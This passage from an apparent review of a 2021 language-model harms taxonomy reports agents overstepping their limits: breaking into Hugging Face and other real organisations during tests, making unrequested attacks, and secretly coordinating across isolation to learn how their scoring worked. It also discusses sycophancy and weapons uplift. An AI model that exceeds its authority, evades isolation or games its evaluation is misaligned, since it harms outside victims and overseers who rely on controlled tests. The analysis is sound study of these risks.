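The paper omits sycophancy largely because it studies raw models, and the incentive to flatter appears only when a company trains a model on people's ratings. But the paper also covers general conversational agents, and *Alignment of Language Agents*, which shares some of its authors, had already discussed systems that influence their own ratings. The authors therefore had enough material to predict sycophancy and could have given it an entry.

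#### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without OpenAI's authorisation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

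The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic had similar problems. It disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. In September the UK AI Security Institute reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested in a simulation with some safeguards switched off. In 29 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. An older OpenAI model did so in 6 per cent. These figures exclude failed attempts, so the newer model may have been better at hacking rather than more likely to try it.

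The taxonomy does not classify these incidents well. It lists cyber threats under malicious uses, which it defines as harm that people intend. The Chinese campaign of 2025 fits that definition because people chose the victims, but it seems that no person intended the attack on Hugging Face. That incident is much closer to objective gaming, since the agents apparently focused mainly on how the test scored them.

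The first report omitted this kind of attack mainly because Weidinger and colleagues had set aside capabilities that they expected to be several years away. The attack came four and a half years after that report, so their sense of the timing was reasonable. But the decision hurt readers who took the word "comprehensive" literally and planned only for the six areas.

#### Help with biological and chemical weapons

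The 2021 report mentions weapons in a heading, but only in connection with computer code. Neither version discusses at any length whether a model's answers could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

By 2026 developers were treating this as one of the most serious risks. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document on the models' safety tests, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. In February Anthropic had reported that two earlier models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in certain tests where they operated a computer. Axios wrote that the company considered the risk low but not negligible.

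People have also tried to misuse language models. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 includes biological cases, and WDBO, an American radio station, reported that one user had asked Claude for help in making a virus more harmful. Asking for such help is far from making a weapon, because laboratory work also requires equipment, materials and practical skill. Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with such work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They used models from mid-2025, so their results may not hold for the much stronger models that followed.

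The scope Weidinger and colleagues chose does not explain well why they left out dangerous instructions. A single user getting such instructions from a text-only model is a simple case of malicious use, and true information that helps someone do harm is what "information hazard" means. They may have thought that useful help of this kind was still years away, in which case they misjudged how soon developers would have to prepare for it. By October 2023 they had added instructions for making dangerous things to their revised list.
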